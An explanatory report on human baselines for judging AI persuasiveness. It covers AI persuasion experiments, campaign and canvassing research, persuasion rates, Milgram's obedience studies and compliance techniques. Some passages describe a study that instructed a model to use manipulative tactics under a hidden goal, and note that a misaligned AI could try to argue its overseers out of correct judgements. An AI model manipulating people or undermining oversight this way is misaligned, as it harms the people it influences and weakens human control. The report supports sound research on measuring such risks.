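# Are people more easily persuaded by AI than by one another? Human baselines for measuring AI influence

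## What does it mean to say that AI is more persuasive than people?

AI persuasion is an attempt by an artificial intelligence system to change what a person believes, prefers or does. Most research on it concerns large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can hold a conversation. Researchers have had LLMs argue for government policies, ask for charitable donations and answer parents' questions about vaccines, and have then measured the effects on the people in those conversations.

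Showing that AI is "more persuasive" than people requires evidence about people as well as AI. Psychologists and communication scholars were studying how people influence one another long before LLMs existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. In this report, the persuader is the person or AI system trying to change the belief, attitude or behaviour of another person, the target.

### Persuasion, compliance, manipulation and deception

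Suppose a caller asks a man for £20 for a children's charity. She explains what the charity does and answers his doubts about its running costs. He comes to think it deserves support and gives the money, so she has persuaded him. Worthington, in *What is Persuasion?*, takes from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe five features that clear cases of persuasion share: the attempt succeeds, the persuader intends it to, the target has some freedom to refuse, the influence works through communication, and the target's mental state changes. Miller and Levine, in *Persuasion*, also require "private acceptance", which rules out a man who agrees aloud only to end the call. Persuasion does not require a donation, since the caller has still changed the man's mind if he ends the call admiring the charity but keeps his £20.

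He might instead hand over the £20 with his opinion of the charity unchanged, because saying yes was the quickest way to end the call. He would then have complied without being persuaded, though compliance can also accompany a change of belief. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define compliance as acquiescence to a request, and give a door-to-door charity collection as an example. The request can be implicit, as when a political advertisement praises a candidate without asking for a vote, but the target recognises that someone is urging him to respond in a particular way.

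Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had LLMs talk to UK adults about real petitions, then recorded how much each person supported the petition and whether they signed it with a real name and email address. The first study compared 15 versions of the AI persuader. The versions that raised support most were not the ones that collected the most signatures (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A second study, of eight persuasion strategies, found a correlation of 0.18, which chance could easily produce. Telling the LLM to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy. With so few versions to compare, and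 fairly small differences in signing among them, the studies could have missed a modest relation. An exploratory analysis suggests why the two outcomes might differ. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had.

The caller could also use less reputable methods, such as making the man feel guilty about his comfortable house or ringing every evening until he gives in. Many people would call that manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or undermines the target's reasoning, but philosophers have no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most of the proposals into three rough families. Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, often by staying hidden, but a guilt trip or a nightly call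 is hard to miss. Others call it trickery, which covers the guilt trip, because the man feels more guilt than the facts warrant, but not the nightly calls. A third group treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers the calls, though most of them think pressure accounts for only some manipulation. Threatening to hurt the man would be coercion, because it would take away the freedom to refuse that persuasion leaves him.

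*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives working definitions of rational persuasion and manipulation by AI systems. An AI system's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways that tend to degrade the person's decision-making. Both definitions depend on what the output is likely to do, so applying them does not require deciding whether an LLM can intend anything, as O'Keefe's account would. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who gives a client good scientific reasons to exercise and also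 shames the client about their body.

El-Sayed and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation, since a manipulator can also work on someone's emotions without planting any false belief. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. If the caller invents a charity, she has lied, but she has deceived the man only if he believes her. She can also deceive him without lying. Suppose a sponsor doubles every gift to the charity all year round, and the caller tells the man that the sponsor will double whatever he gives tonight. Her statement is true, but she says it to make him think the offer ends at midnight. Philosophers call this a palter.

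Researchers usually measure persuasion by how much people change their beliefs or behaviour, which doesn't distinguish honest argument from manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro, measured the model's use of manipulative tactics separately from its effect on people. In two conditions, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal. In the first they told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the second they told it not to deceive and didn't tell it to manipulate. On questions of public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies in the first condition and 8.8% in the second, but the share of people who changed their beliefs or behaviour did not differ significantly. The size of an effect is therefore poor evidence of whether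 a model used manipulation.

### Two comparisons in one phrase

The phrase "human susceptibility compared with AI" can refer to two questions. One is whether people yield more to AI than to other people. Every target is then a person and only the persuader varies, as when we compare how readily a man donates when an AI system calls him and when a human fundraiser does. The other question is whether people yield more than AI systems do. In that case the same fundraiser would make her appeal to both the man and an AI assistant authorized to spend its owner's money.

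Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. People could find AI callers hard to resist and still be harder to persuade than an AI assistant. Most of what follows is about whether people are more easily persuaded by AI than by one another. Attempts to persuade AI systems are discussed only near the end.

"Susceptibility" can also mislead by implying a special weakness for machines. If the man gives more to AI callers, it may be only because they knew more about the charity, and a human caller with the same facts might have done as well.

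### The basic experiment

Most of the evidence comes from variations on one design. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. Each target first rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the target to a text conversation with a persuader or to a control group. Conversations ran for two to ten turns, each consisting of a message from the target and a reply, and half of those with a persuader lasted 14 minutes or more. Afterwards, the target rated the same position again.

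Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation they are about to have. If people chose their own group, those who chose to talk politics with an AI system might be more open-minded than those who declined, and researchers couldn't tell how much of any difference between the groups came from the conversation.

The control group is needed because people's answers drift even when nobody tries to persuade them, as they think the question over or read it more carefully the second time. Hackenburg and colleagues used an active control, meaning a control group that has the same kind of conversation on a neutral subject. Its members also chatted with an LLM, so chatting with one cannot by itself explain a difference between the groups.

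The persuasive effect is the average difference in outcome between targets who met a persuader and similar targets in the control group. The following numbers are invented:

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuader | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Control | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| Human persuader | no data | no data | no data |

Targets who talked to the AI moved 12 points. The control group moved 3 points with nobody arguing at all, so the AI can take credit only for the rest:

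persuasive effect = (62 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 12 − 3 = 9 pp

Some researchers subtract only the final averages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect as the treatment group's average opinion after the conversation minus the control group's, which here is 62 − 53, or 9 pp again. The two methods agree because random assignment gives both groups the same starting average, apart from chance differences. The rating beforehand is still useful because targets start anywhere from 0 to 100, and adjusting for each target's starting rating lets an analysis detect a 9-point effect with far fewer people.

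An effect of 9 pp is an average, so it does not mean that 9% of the targets changed sides. Each target might have moved 9 points, or one in ten might have moved 90 while the others stayed where they were. The same calculation works for behaviour. In a later experiment in the same 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each target a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. If the outcome is the percentage of the bonus donated, an effect of 1 pp means that targets gave an average of one extra penny each.

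The first two rows of the table don't show whether 9 pp makes the AI unusually persuasive, because no human persuader took part. Suppose a human volunteer had talked to similar targets about the same policy for the same length of time. If she had achieved 4 pp, the AI would have been more than twice as effective as she was. If she had achieved 9 pp, they would have been equally effective, and if she had achieved 14 pp, the AI would have been less effective. The missing row is the human baseline, a measurement of what human persuaders achieve that serves as the standard of comparison for an AI system. If the baseline were 4 pp, the AI's advantage would be 9 − 4 = 5 pp.

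Some of the largest studies in the field did not include human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 LLMs. They could compare the LLMs closely with one another, and found, for example, that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 had an effect of 11.76 pp, compared with 8.62 pp for one from August 2024. They did not need human persuaders to study what makes an LLM persuasive, but we cannot tell from their experiments whether a person would have had an effect smaller than 8.62 pp or larger than 11.76 pp.

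Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, with a control group that read information cards. This design can show whether talking to Gemini 3 Pro changes more minds than reading does. On policy and finance, it did on most measures. On health, people who talked to the model when it had not been instructed to manipulate them were less likely to strengthen an existing belief than people who read the cards. Because the cards argued for one side, an advantage over them is not directly comparable to an advantage over a chat about nothing in particular.

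### What depends on the answer

Political campaigns in the United States send billions of text messages each election cycle, and volunteers use texting platforms to hold two-way conversations with voters. LLMs can now hold these conversations instead. If they persuade voters about as well as volunteers do, campaigns gain cheap labour. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their study of expert persuaders that if LLMs are more persuasive than people, whoever has the most capable AI system could win a contest even against a rival with the stronger case.

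Fraud is different because an AI system can do serious damage without being more persuasive than a person. Swindlers have always needed people to do the talking, which has limited how many scams they could run. An LLM that is only as persuasive as a human swindler removes that limit. Comparing AI with human fraudsters would help a bank see whether it faces more convincing scams or only more of them. Customers who can spot a human swindler have some protection against an equally skilled AI, but much less against a better one.

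In public health, whether AI is more persuasive than people matters for deciding how to spend money. The Chinese trial *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* compared two weeks with a chatbot to usual care among 2,671 parents. In the chatbot group, 7.1% had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, against 1.8% in the usual-care group. This is good evidence that the chatbot was better than usual care, but it doesn't show whether a nurse phoning parents would have done more, which a health department choosing between the two would want to know. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* mentions a separate HPV trial in which an LLM chatbot raised people's intention to vaccinate in the short term but had no lasting advantage over ordinary public-health materials.

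The comparison also matters for human oversight of AI. People audit AI systems and decide whether to act on their advice, and a system whose aims conflict with its overseers' could try to argue them out of a correct judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues count this among the risks of persuasive AI. Organisations developed safeguards such as second signatures and outside inspectors with human persuaders in mind. How well these work against an AI system depends partly on how much better it argues than the colleagues and salespeople whom reviewers are used to resisting.

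## How much do people usually change one another's minds?

Political scientists have tested attempts at persuasion in hundreds of experiments, most of them about candidates and policies. Economists have done the same for charity appeals and advertising. The effects range from zero to more than 10 percentage points, and the same persuaders can succeed in one setting and fail in another, so no single human baseline suits comparisons with every AI system.

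### Campaign contact and advertising

American general elections are one of the settings where people persuade one another least. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments on voters during real campaigns. Forty came from earlier research and covered mail, phone calls, advertisements and home visits. Contact in the last two months before a general election changed people's choice of candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that campaigns persuade about one in 800 of the voters they contact.

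They ran the other nine studies with Working America, a canvassing organisation. Voters first answered an online survey on dozens of topics, so that they would not connect it with the canvasser who later came to the door. Canvassers then gave some voters a pitch for a candidate and others a placebo message. The follow-up surveys went only to people who had answered the door, so everyone in the comparison had met a canvasser. In surveys taken close to the 2016 election, the pitch had no detectable effect. Combining the new studies with the earlier ones on visits and phone calls gave an average effect of 0.58 pp, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

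The canvassers were capable of persuading voters. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 pp, measured a week after the visits. All the candidates in a primary belong to one party, so voters can't use party labels to choose between them. Ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a policy, also carry no party label, and campaign contact had an average effect of 3.2 pp on those votes.

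Professional advertisements have also had small effects, even on people who certainly saw them. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, a new sample of Americans watched either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then answered a short survey. The average advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 1.2 pp on a scale from 0 to 100. Its effect on vote intention was 0.7 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. These figures are for one more advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, so a whole campaign's advertising could have a larger effect.

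Researchers have also tested online advertising outside surveys. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured how digital advertisements, shown more than 1.1 million times, affected the Democratic vote share in the places that received them, and found a small effect. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an eight-month, $8.9 million programme urging people to vote against Donald Trump. On average, it did not change turnout, though turnout is a different outcome from candidate choice.

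### Deep canvassing

The best evidence that strangers can lastingly change minds comes from deep canvassing, in which canvassers hold long, non-judgmental conversations on the doorstep. An early paper on the method, published in *Science* in 2014, reported that a short conversation could have a lasting effect on opinions about gay marriage. But Broockman and Kalla found problems with the paper when they tried to repeat the work, as Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts. The first author admitted to falsifying some details, and the journal retracted the paper.

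Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, then tested the method in Miami. They invited 68,378 registered voters to take a survey; 1,825 took it, and 501 of those later came to the door when canvassers visited. Canvassers talked with some of them about recycling. They talked with the others for about ten minutes about transgender people, and asked them to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different. Afterwards, this second group rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly than the recycling group did on a 0 to 100 "feeling thermometer", and they were still more accepting three months later.

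In the first two follow-up surveys, however, the groups did not differ in their support for a law against discrimination. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender". Once the survey defined it, people who had had the conversation were 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3, or 6 pp on a 0 to 100 scale. An attack advertisement then lowered support in both groups but left a gap of about the same size.

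Larger studies found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. It gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the standard deviation on a 0 to 100 scale were 25 points, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations would be 2 points. The Miami conversations had an effect of 0.16 standard deviations. In the three new experiments, the effect was 0.08 for conversations about unauthorized immigrants, 0.08 for a second doorstep study about transgender people, and 0.04 for phone conversations. These averages include people who answered the door or phone but declined to talk, so the effects on those who did talk were larger.

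The immigration experiment also tested which part of the conversation mattered. Some voters heard arguments and corrections of common misconceptions, much as in an ordinary political canvass. Others heard the same arguments and exchanged personal stories with the canvasser. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. With the stories, the average share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%, and the effect on attitudes lasted at least four months. The conversations with stories were also longer, averaging 11 minutes rather than 5, but longer conversations did not work better in the second experiment, where showing voters a video of a transgender woman telling her story worked as well as showing the video and exchanging stories.

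Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, tested three ways of using stories separately. Their results favoured "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experiences of someone from the group facing prejudice.

The effects of deep canvassing do not always last so well. In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti‐Carceral Attitudes?*, Brock‐Petroshius and Gilens (2025) used it to build support for jailing fewer people. Support was higher a week later, but the effect held up less well after voters saw an opposing message and after six months. Ordinary canvassing may even backfire. In *Pounding the Pavement*, Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues (2026) sent canvassers to voters in Broome County, New York, with gentle arguments for or against regulating campaign finance, and the arguments against it may have increased support for reform. In-person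 deep canvassing is still a demanding standard for a machine to meet, and Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it as the benchmark for an automated version in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*.

### The persuasion rate

A campaign that reaches few people will look weak even if it persuades many of those it reaches. So will one whose audience mostly agreed already. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence*, adjust for both with the persuasion rate, which estimates the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded. It applies to outcomes with two possible values, such as voting or not voting:

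persuasion rate = 100 × (yT − yC) ÷ (eT − eC) ÷ (1 − y0)

yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the persuader wants, and eT and eC are the shares of each group that receive the message. y0 is the share that would have done it with no message.

Suppose canvassers set out to visit a randomly chosen group of voters and manage to speak to half of them. Nobody in the control group meets a canvasser. Support for a proposal is 33% in the treatment group and 30% in the control group, so:

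persuasion rate = 100 × (0.33 − 0.30) ÷ 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 8.6%

The 3-point difference came entirely from the half of the group that met a canvasser, so the effect among those people was 6 percentage points. Out of every 100 of them, 30 would have supported the proposal anyway. The 6 extra supporters came from the other 70, so canvassing persuaded about 8.6% of the people who would not otherwise have supported the proposal (6 ÷ 70).

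The same canvass can therefore be correctly described as having an effect of 3 pp, an effect of 6 pp or a persuasion rate of 8.6%. If every target in an AI experiment had a conversation with the AI system, the matching figure for the canvassers is 6 pp, and using 3 pp would make the AI look twice as effective relative to the canvassers.

Researchers often cannot observe y0, so they substitute the control group's result. This is exact in the example because nobody in the control group heard the message, but it is less accurate when some of them do. If 75% of the treatment group and 25% of the control group had heard it, y0 would be 28.5% rather than 30%, and the rate would be 8.4%. More fundamentally, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula often overstates the true rate.

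DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated persuasion rates for many earlier studies, including these:

| Attempt | Outcome | Control group | Treatment group | Difference in exposure | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to three mailed cards, New Haven, 1998 | Voted | 42.2% | 42.8% | 100% (assumed) | 1.0% |
| Canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Voted | 44.8% | 47.2% | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| Canvassing, six cities, 2001 | Voted | 28.6% | 31.0% | 29.3% | 11.5% |
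| Unsurprising newspaper endorsement, 2000 | Supported Al Gore | 75.0% | 75.5% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Surprising newspaper endorsement, 2000 | Supported Al Gore | 52.0% | 55.1% | 100% | 6.5% |
| Doorstep appeal for a university centre, 2004 | Gave money | 0% (assumed) | 10.8% | 36.3% | 29.7% |
| Doorstep appeal for an out-of-state charity, 2008 | Gave money | 0% (assumed) | 4.6% | 41.7% | 11.0% |

The figure for mailed cards is a minimum, because it assumes that everyone read them. The rates in the table vary so much that there is probably no universal rate. Even the rates for two doorstep appeals for money differ almost threefold. DellaVigna and Gentzkow do not expect a constant rate either, because it depends on the quality of the message, the persuader's incentives and what the audience already believes. The rates for voting and giving may also include people who complied without being persuaded.

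### Why effects shrink outside surveys

Survey experiments tend to find larger effects than field experiments, partly because they guarantee attention. In the study of presidential advertisements, more than nine in ten people who had watched a campaign advertisement said they had seen one. In New Haven, canvassers reached little more than a quarter of the people on their lists, and an advertiser cannot know how many viewers have left the room. But lack of attention cannot explain why Working America's canvassers failed to change minds in 2016, because the analysis included only people who had answered the door.

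Kalla and Broockman put more weight on competing messages. Near a general election, voters have already heard most of the arguments they would remember, and many decide by party label. This is different from rival campaigns cancelling each other out. Opponents did not know which voters were in the treatment group, so they could not have aimed their replies at them.

Research on turnout shows a similar pattern. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* re-examined 240 field experiments and found effects 33% to 76% smaller in high-profile elections. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that experiments that test one message in isolation probably overstate its effect in a real campaign.

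The timing of the survey also matters. In late August and early September 2016, Working America's canvassers in Ohio raised support for their Senate candidate by about 6 pp, as measured soon after the visits, but the effect was gone by election day. A single early survey would have missed this decline. Effects do not always fade, as the deep canvassing studies show, but we cannot infer much about how long an effect will last from an immediate measurement.

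People with settled opinions are harder to persuade. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, showed 291 messages to 113,742 people in four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential election. Voters responded more to information about the candidate they knew less about, and messages containing more information were more persuasive. Party loyalty therefore doesn't fully explain why campaigns have small effects. Voters may also have already heard most of what campaigns tell them. A survey about an obscure policy may likewise find larger effects than one about a famous politician because people know less about the policy, whether the persuader is a person or an AI.

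### What makes a difference

Someone designing a persuasive message must decide whether to use humour, state the conclusion outright or stress gains rather than losses, among other things. The communication scholars Daniel O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken combined 1,149 studies of 30 such choices and found that most made little difference on average. The typical correlation between a choice and the message's persuasiveness was about 0.10, which means the choice accounted for about 1% of the variation in persuasion.

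Utrecht University's *Is there a golden formula for designing the most persuasive message?* also describes the prediction intervals the researchers calculated, which give the range in which a new study's result is likely to fall. These intervals included both negative and positive values, so the option that works better on average may well do worse in a new study.

Political advertising looks much the same. Coppock and colleagues found that attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and that Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts. Individual experiments produced a few striking results, about as many as would be expected by chance. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen one large success and three advertisements that backfired. In a draft of his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019), Coppock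 argues more generally that persuasive information moves people in the same direction and by about the same amount.

Small differences can still matter to a campaign. In 2018 and 2020, Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns hired the technology company Swayable to test 617 of their advertisements in survey experiments. The average effect on vote choice was 2.3 pp for lower offices in 2018, 1.2 pp for lower offices in 2020 and 0.8 pp in the 2020 presidential race. The true effects of individual advertisements typically differed from these averages by about half, so an advertisement 50% more persuasive than average was fairly common. None of the usual theories about tone, emotion or messenger reliably predicted which advertisements would be more persuasive, so campaigns had to test them to find out.

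Who delivers a message can matter much more than how it is worded. In *What Persuades Voters?* (Barton, Castillo and Petrie, 2014), home visits by candidates for local office raised their support by about 21 percentage points, though the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to 41 points. Barton and colleagues concluded that a personal visit signals the candidate's quality because it takes the candidate's own time and effort, a signal that a paid canvasser with the same leaflet could not send.

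Campaigns can also persuade more people by choosing the right targets. Working America used its early experiments in 2016 to identify voters who seemed persuadable, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, report that in one state this approach produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. That estimate did not come from a randomised comparison, and they caution that the rare successes near a general election could be flukes.

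How persuasive an AI system looks therefore depends on which human baseline is chosen. The version of GPT-4o that moved opinions by 11.76 pp would look about 90 times as persuasive as campaigners in the last weeks of a general election, whose effect was 0.13 pp. It would look about as persuasive as the canvassers in Philadelphia's primary, whose effect was about 11 pp. Neither comparison is fair, because GPT-4o discussed policies with people who had agreed to take part in a study and who gave their ratings as soon as the conversation ended. The campaigners were trying to change votes and had to find people at home.

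The rate at which people persuade one another varies with the circumstances. To learn whether an AI system is unusually persuasive, researchers have to measure how well humans persuade similar people on the same subject, with the same delay before the final question.

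## When do people do what another person asks?

Most of the effects described so far are changes in opinions or votes. Persuaders often want something more immediate, such as a signature, a donation or a password, which people can give without changing their minds. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI persuaders that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures, so compliance needs its own human baseline.

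Some people will say yes when simply asked, so the effect of a technique is the share who comply when the persuader uses it minus the share who comply when the persuader only asks.

### Milgram's obedience experiments

The best-known compliance experiments involved orders rather than requests. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from the New Haven, Connecticut, area for what they thought was a memory study at Yale. Each man acted as the "teacher" and tested a "learner" in the next room. The learner was an accountant working for Milgram, and the teacher had seen him strapped into a chair. The teacher was told to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in 15-volt steps to 450, though the shocks were in fact fake.

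At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. After 315 volts he made no sound. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four set replies, beginning with a polite request to continue and ending with the claim that the teacher had no other choice. The session ended only if the teacher still refused after the fourth reply.

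All 40 men continued to at least 300 volts, and 26 (65%) continued to 450. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter. Their behavior looks more like compliance than persuasion, because men who had come to think the shocks were right would have had less reason to be so distressed.

Milgram ran more than 20 versions of the experiment, and the 65% comes from only one of them. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% did so, but the rate varied enormously:

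| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the participant read the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Participant could hear the learner cry out from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter left, giving a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
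| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chose the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The last version works as a rough control group, since nobody told the participants to raise the voltage. Subtracting its 2.5% from the 62.5% in the second row suggests the experimenter's orders had an effect of about 60 percentage points. The estimate is rough because Milgram ran the versions one after another, with small groups.

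The table also shows how much a baseline depends on the set-up. An AI system giving orders through a screen is not physically present, so the version in which the experimenter left the room may be a fairer comparison than the famous version.

In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) repeated one version of Milgram's experiment with 70 adults but stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first protests aloud. Uzelac and Yang, in *Obedience to Authority*, report that 70% of Burger's participants were willing to go on, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's, a difference that chance could explain. Of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts, 79% continued to the end. If the same share of those willing to go on in Burger's study had done so, about 55% of all his participants would have reached 450 volts, compared with 65% in Milgram's version. But Burger had screened out people likely to find the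 experience upsetting and had told the rest several times that they could leave and keep their payment, so they might have stopped sooner than Milgram's participants did. In a 2015 Polish study that used Burger's method, 90% of participants complied fully.

Psychologists still disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought they stopped seeing themselves as responsible and became instruments of the experimenter. Uzelac and Yang favour "engaged followership", the theory that participants wanted to help with what they took to be valuable science. One argument for it is that participants became less likely to comply as the experimenter's replies became more like orders. But Milgram's experimenter always used the replies in the same sequence, so only people who had already resisted three times heard the bluntest one. Uzelac and Yang also describe an experiment with a different unpleasant task,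 in which appeals to science kept people going and orders did not.

Recordings of Milgram's sessions make engaged followership harder to accept. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 of them. The memory test required five steps for every shock, from reading out the question to giving the correct answer. Participants who went to 450 volts skipped at least one step or did it wrong in an average of 48.4% of these sequences, often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming. Those who eventually refused made such errors in only 30.6% of their sequences before refusing. If the obedient participants cared about the science, they followed its procedure poorly, though stress could also have made them careless.

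### Did Milgram's participants believe in the shocks?

If participants in Milgram's experiments suspected that the shocks were fake, their obedience would be weak evidence of whether people will hurt someone on request. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) examines an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed that they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who did not. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the data came from 656 questionnaires. Of these participants, 56% had defied the experimenter at some point, and believers were about two and a half times as likely as non-believers to defy him.

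The psychologist Laura Niemi and the philosophers Edouard Machery and John Doris defend Milgram in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They argue that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, that obedient and defiant participants reported similar levels of belief, and that participants would have had no reason to be so upset if they had known the shocks were fake.

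The two sides partly disagree about what counts as belief. In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram reported that 62.5% of defiant participants and 47.9% of obedient ones said they had "fully believed" that the learner was getting painful shocks. Adding those who had doubts but thought the shocks were probably real raises the figures to about 85% and 74%. Most people in both groups therefore thought the shocks were at least probably real, but those who obeyed had more doubts.

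Even those doubts are hard to interpret, because participants answered the questionnaire after learning that the shocks were fake. By then, someone who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious motive to say that he had suspected it all along. In the 1963 experiment, before revealing the truth, Milgram asked participants how painful the last few shocks had been, and their average answer was 13.42 on a 14-point scale. That is better evidence that they believed the shocks were real, although the question implied that they were.

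If we take the questionnaire answers at face value anyway, Milgram's percentages and the 56% who defied him imply that about 38% of those who fully believed the shocks were real still went to 450 volts. Disbelief could therefore explain some of the obedience, but probably not most of it.

### Small requests and large ones

Few persuaders have the authority of an experimenter in a laboratory. Salespeople and fundraisers rely on gentler methods, two of which psychologists have studied especially closely.

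The first technique, known as foot-in-the-door, is to make a small request and follow it with a larger one. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance Without Pressure*, phoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their homes listing their household products. Of the women who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call.

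In their second experiment, which found a larger effect, Freedman and Fraser asked residents to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns, and 17% agreed. Among people who had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. The researchers suggested that agreeing to the first request leads people to see themselves as people who help with such things.

The door-in-the-face technique makes a large request first, then a smaller one. In *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975) had someone stop students on a university campus and ask them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Of the students who heard only this request, 17% agreed. Others were first asked to work unpaid with young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. They all refused, but 50% then agreed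 to the zoo trip.

Cialdini and colleagues thought that the students felt obliged to give something up because the person asking had given up the large request. In a second experiment, a different person made the smaller request, so nobody appeared to have made a concession, and only about one student in ten agreed. *To comply or not comply* (1975) found a similar pattern when two different organisations made the requests. A third of people agreed to answer 30 questions with no earlier request. After a small request from the other organisation, 51.9% agreed, but after a large one only 21.9% did.

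The average effects across many experiments are much smaller than these famous results. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) combined studies of both techniques and found weak correlations of about 0.1. If half the people in an experiment said yes, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that 55% said yes when the technique was used and 45% when it wasn't. The correlation is about 0.6 for the lawn-sign result and about 0.35 for the zoo result.

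A meta-analysis of 35 years of research on the door-in-the-face technique (Feeley, Anker and Aloe, 2012) examined whether people agreed to a request separately from whether they carried it out. The technique's correlation with verbal agreement was 0.13, but its correlation with carrying out the request was only 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Counting promises may therefore overstate how much a persuader has achieved.

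In *More Evidence on Interpersonal Yielding*, Reingen and Kernan (1979) tested the foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face techniques in the field with a commercial request for information. The foot-in-the-door did better than the door-in-the-face, but compliance did not differ significantly from that in the control group.

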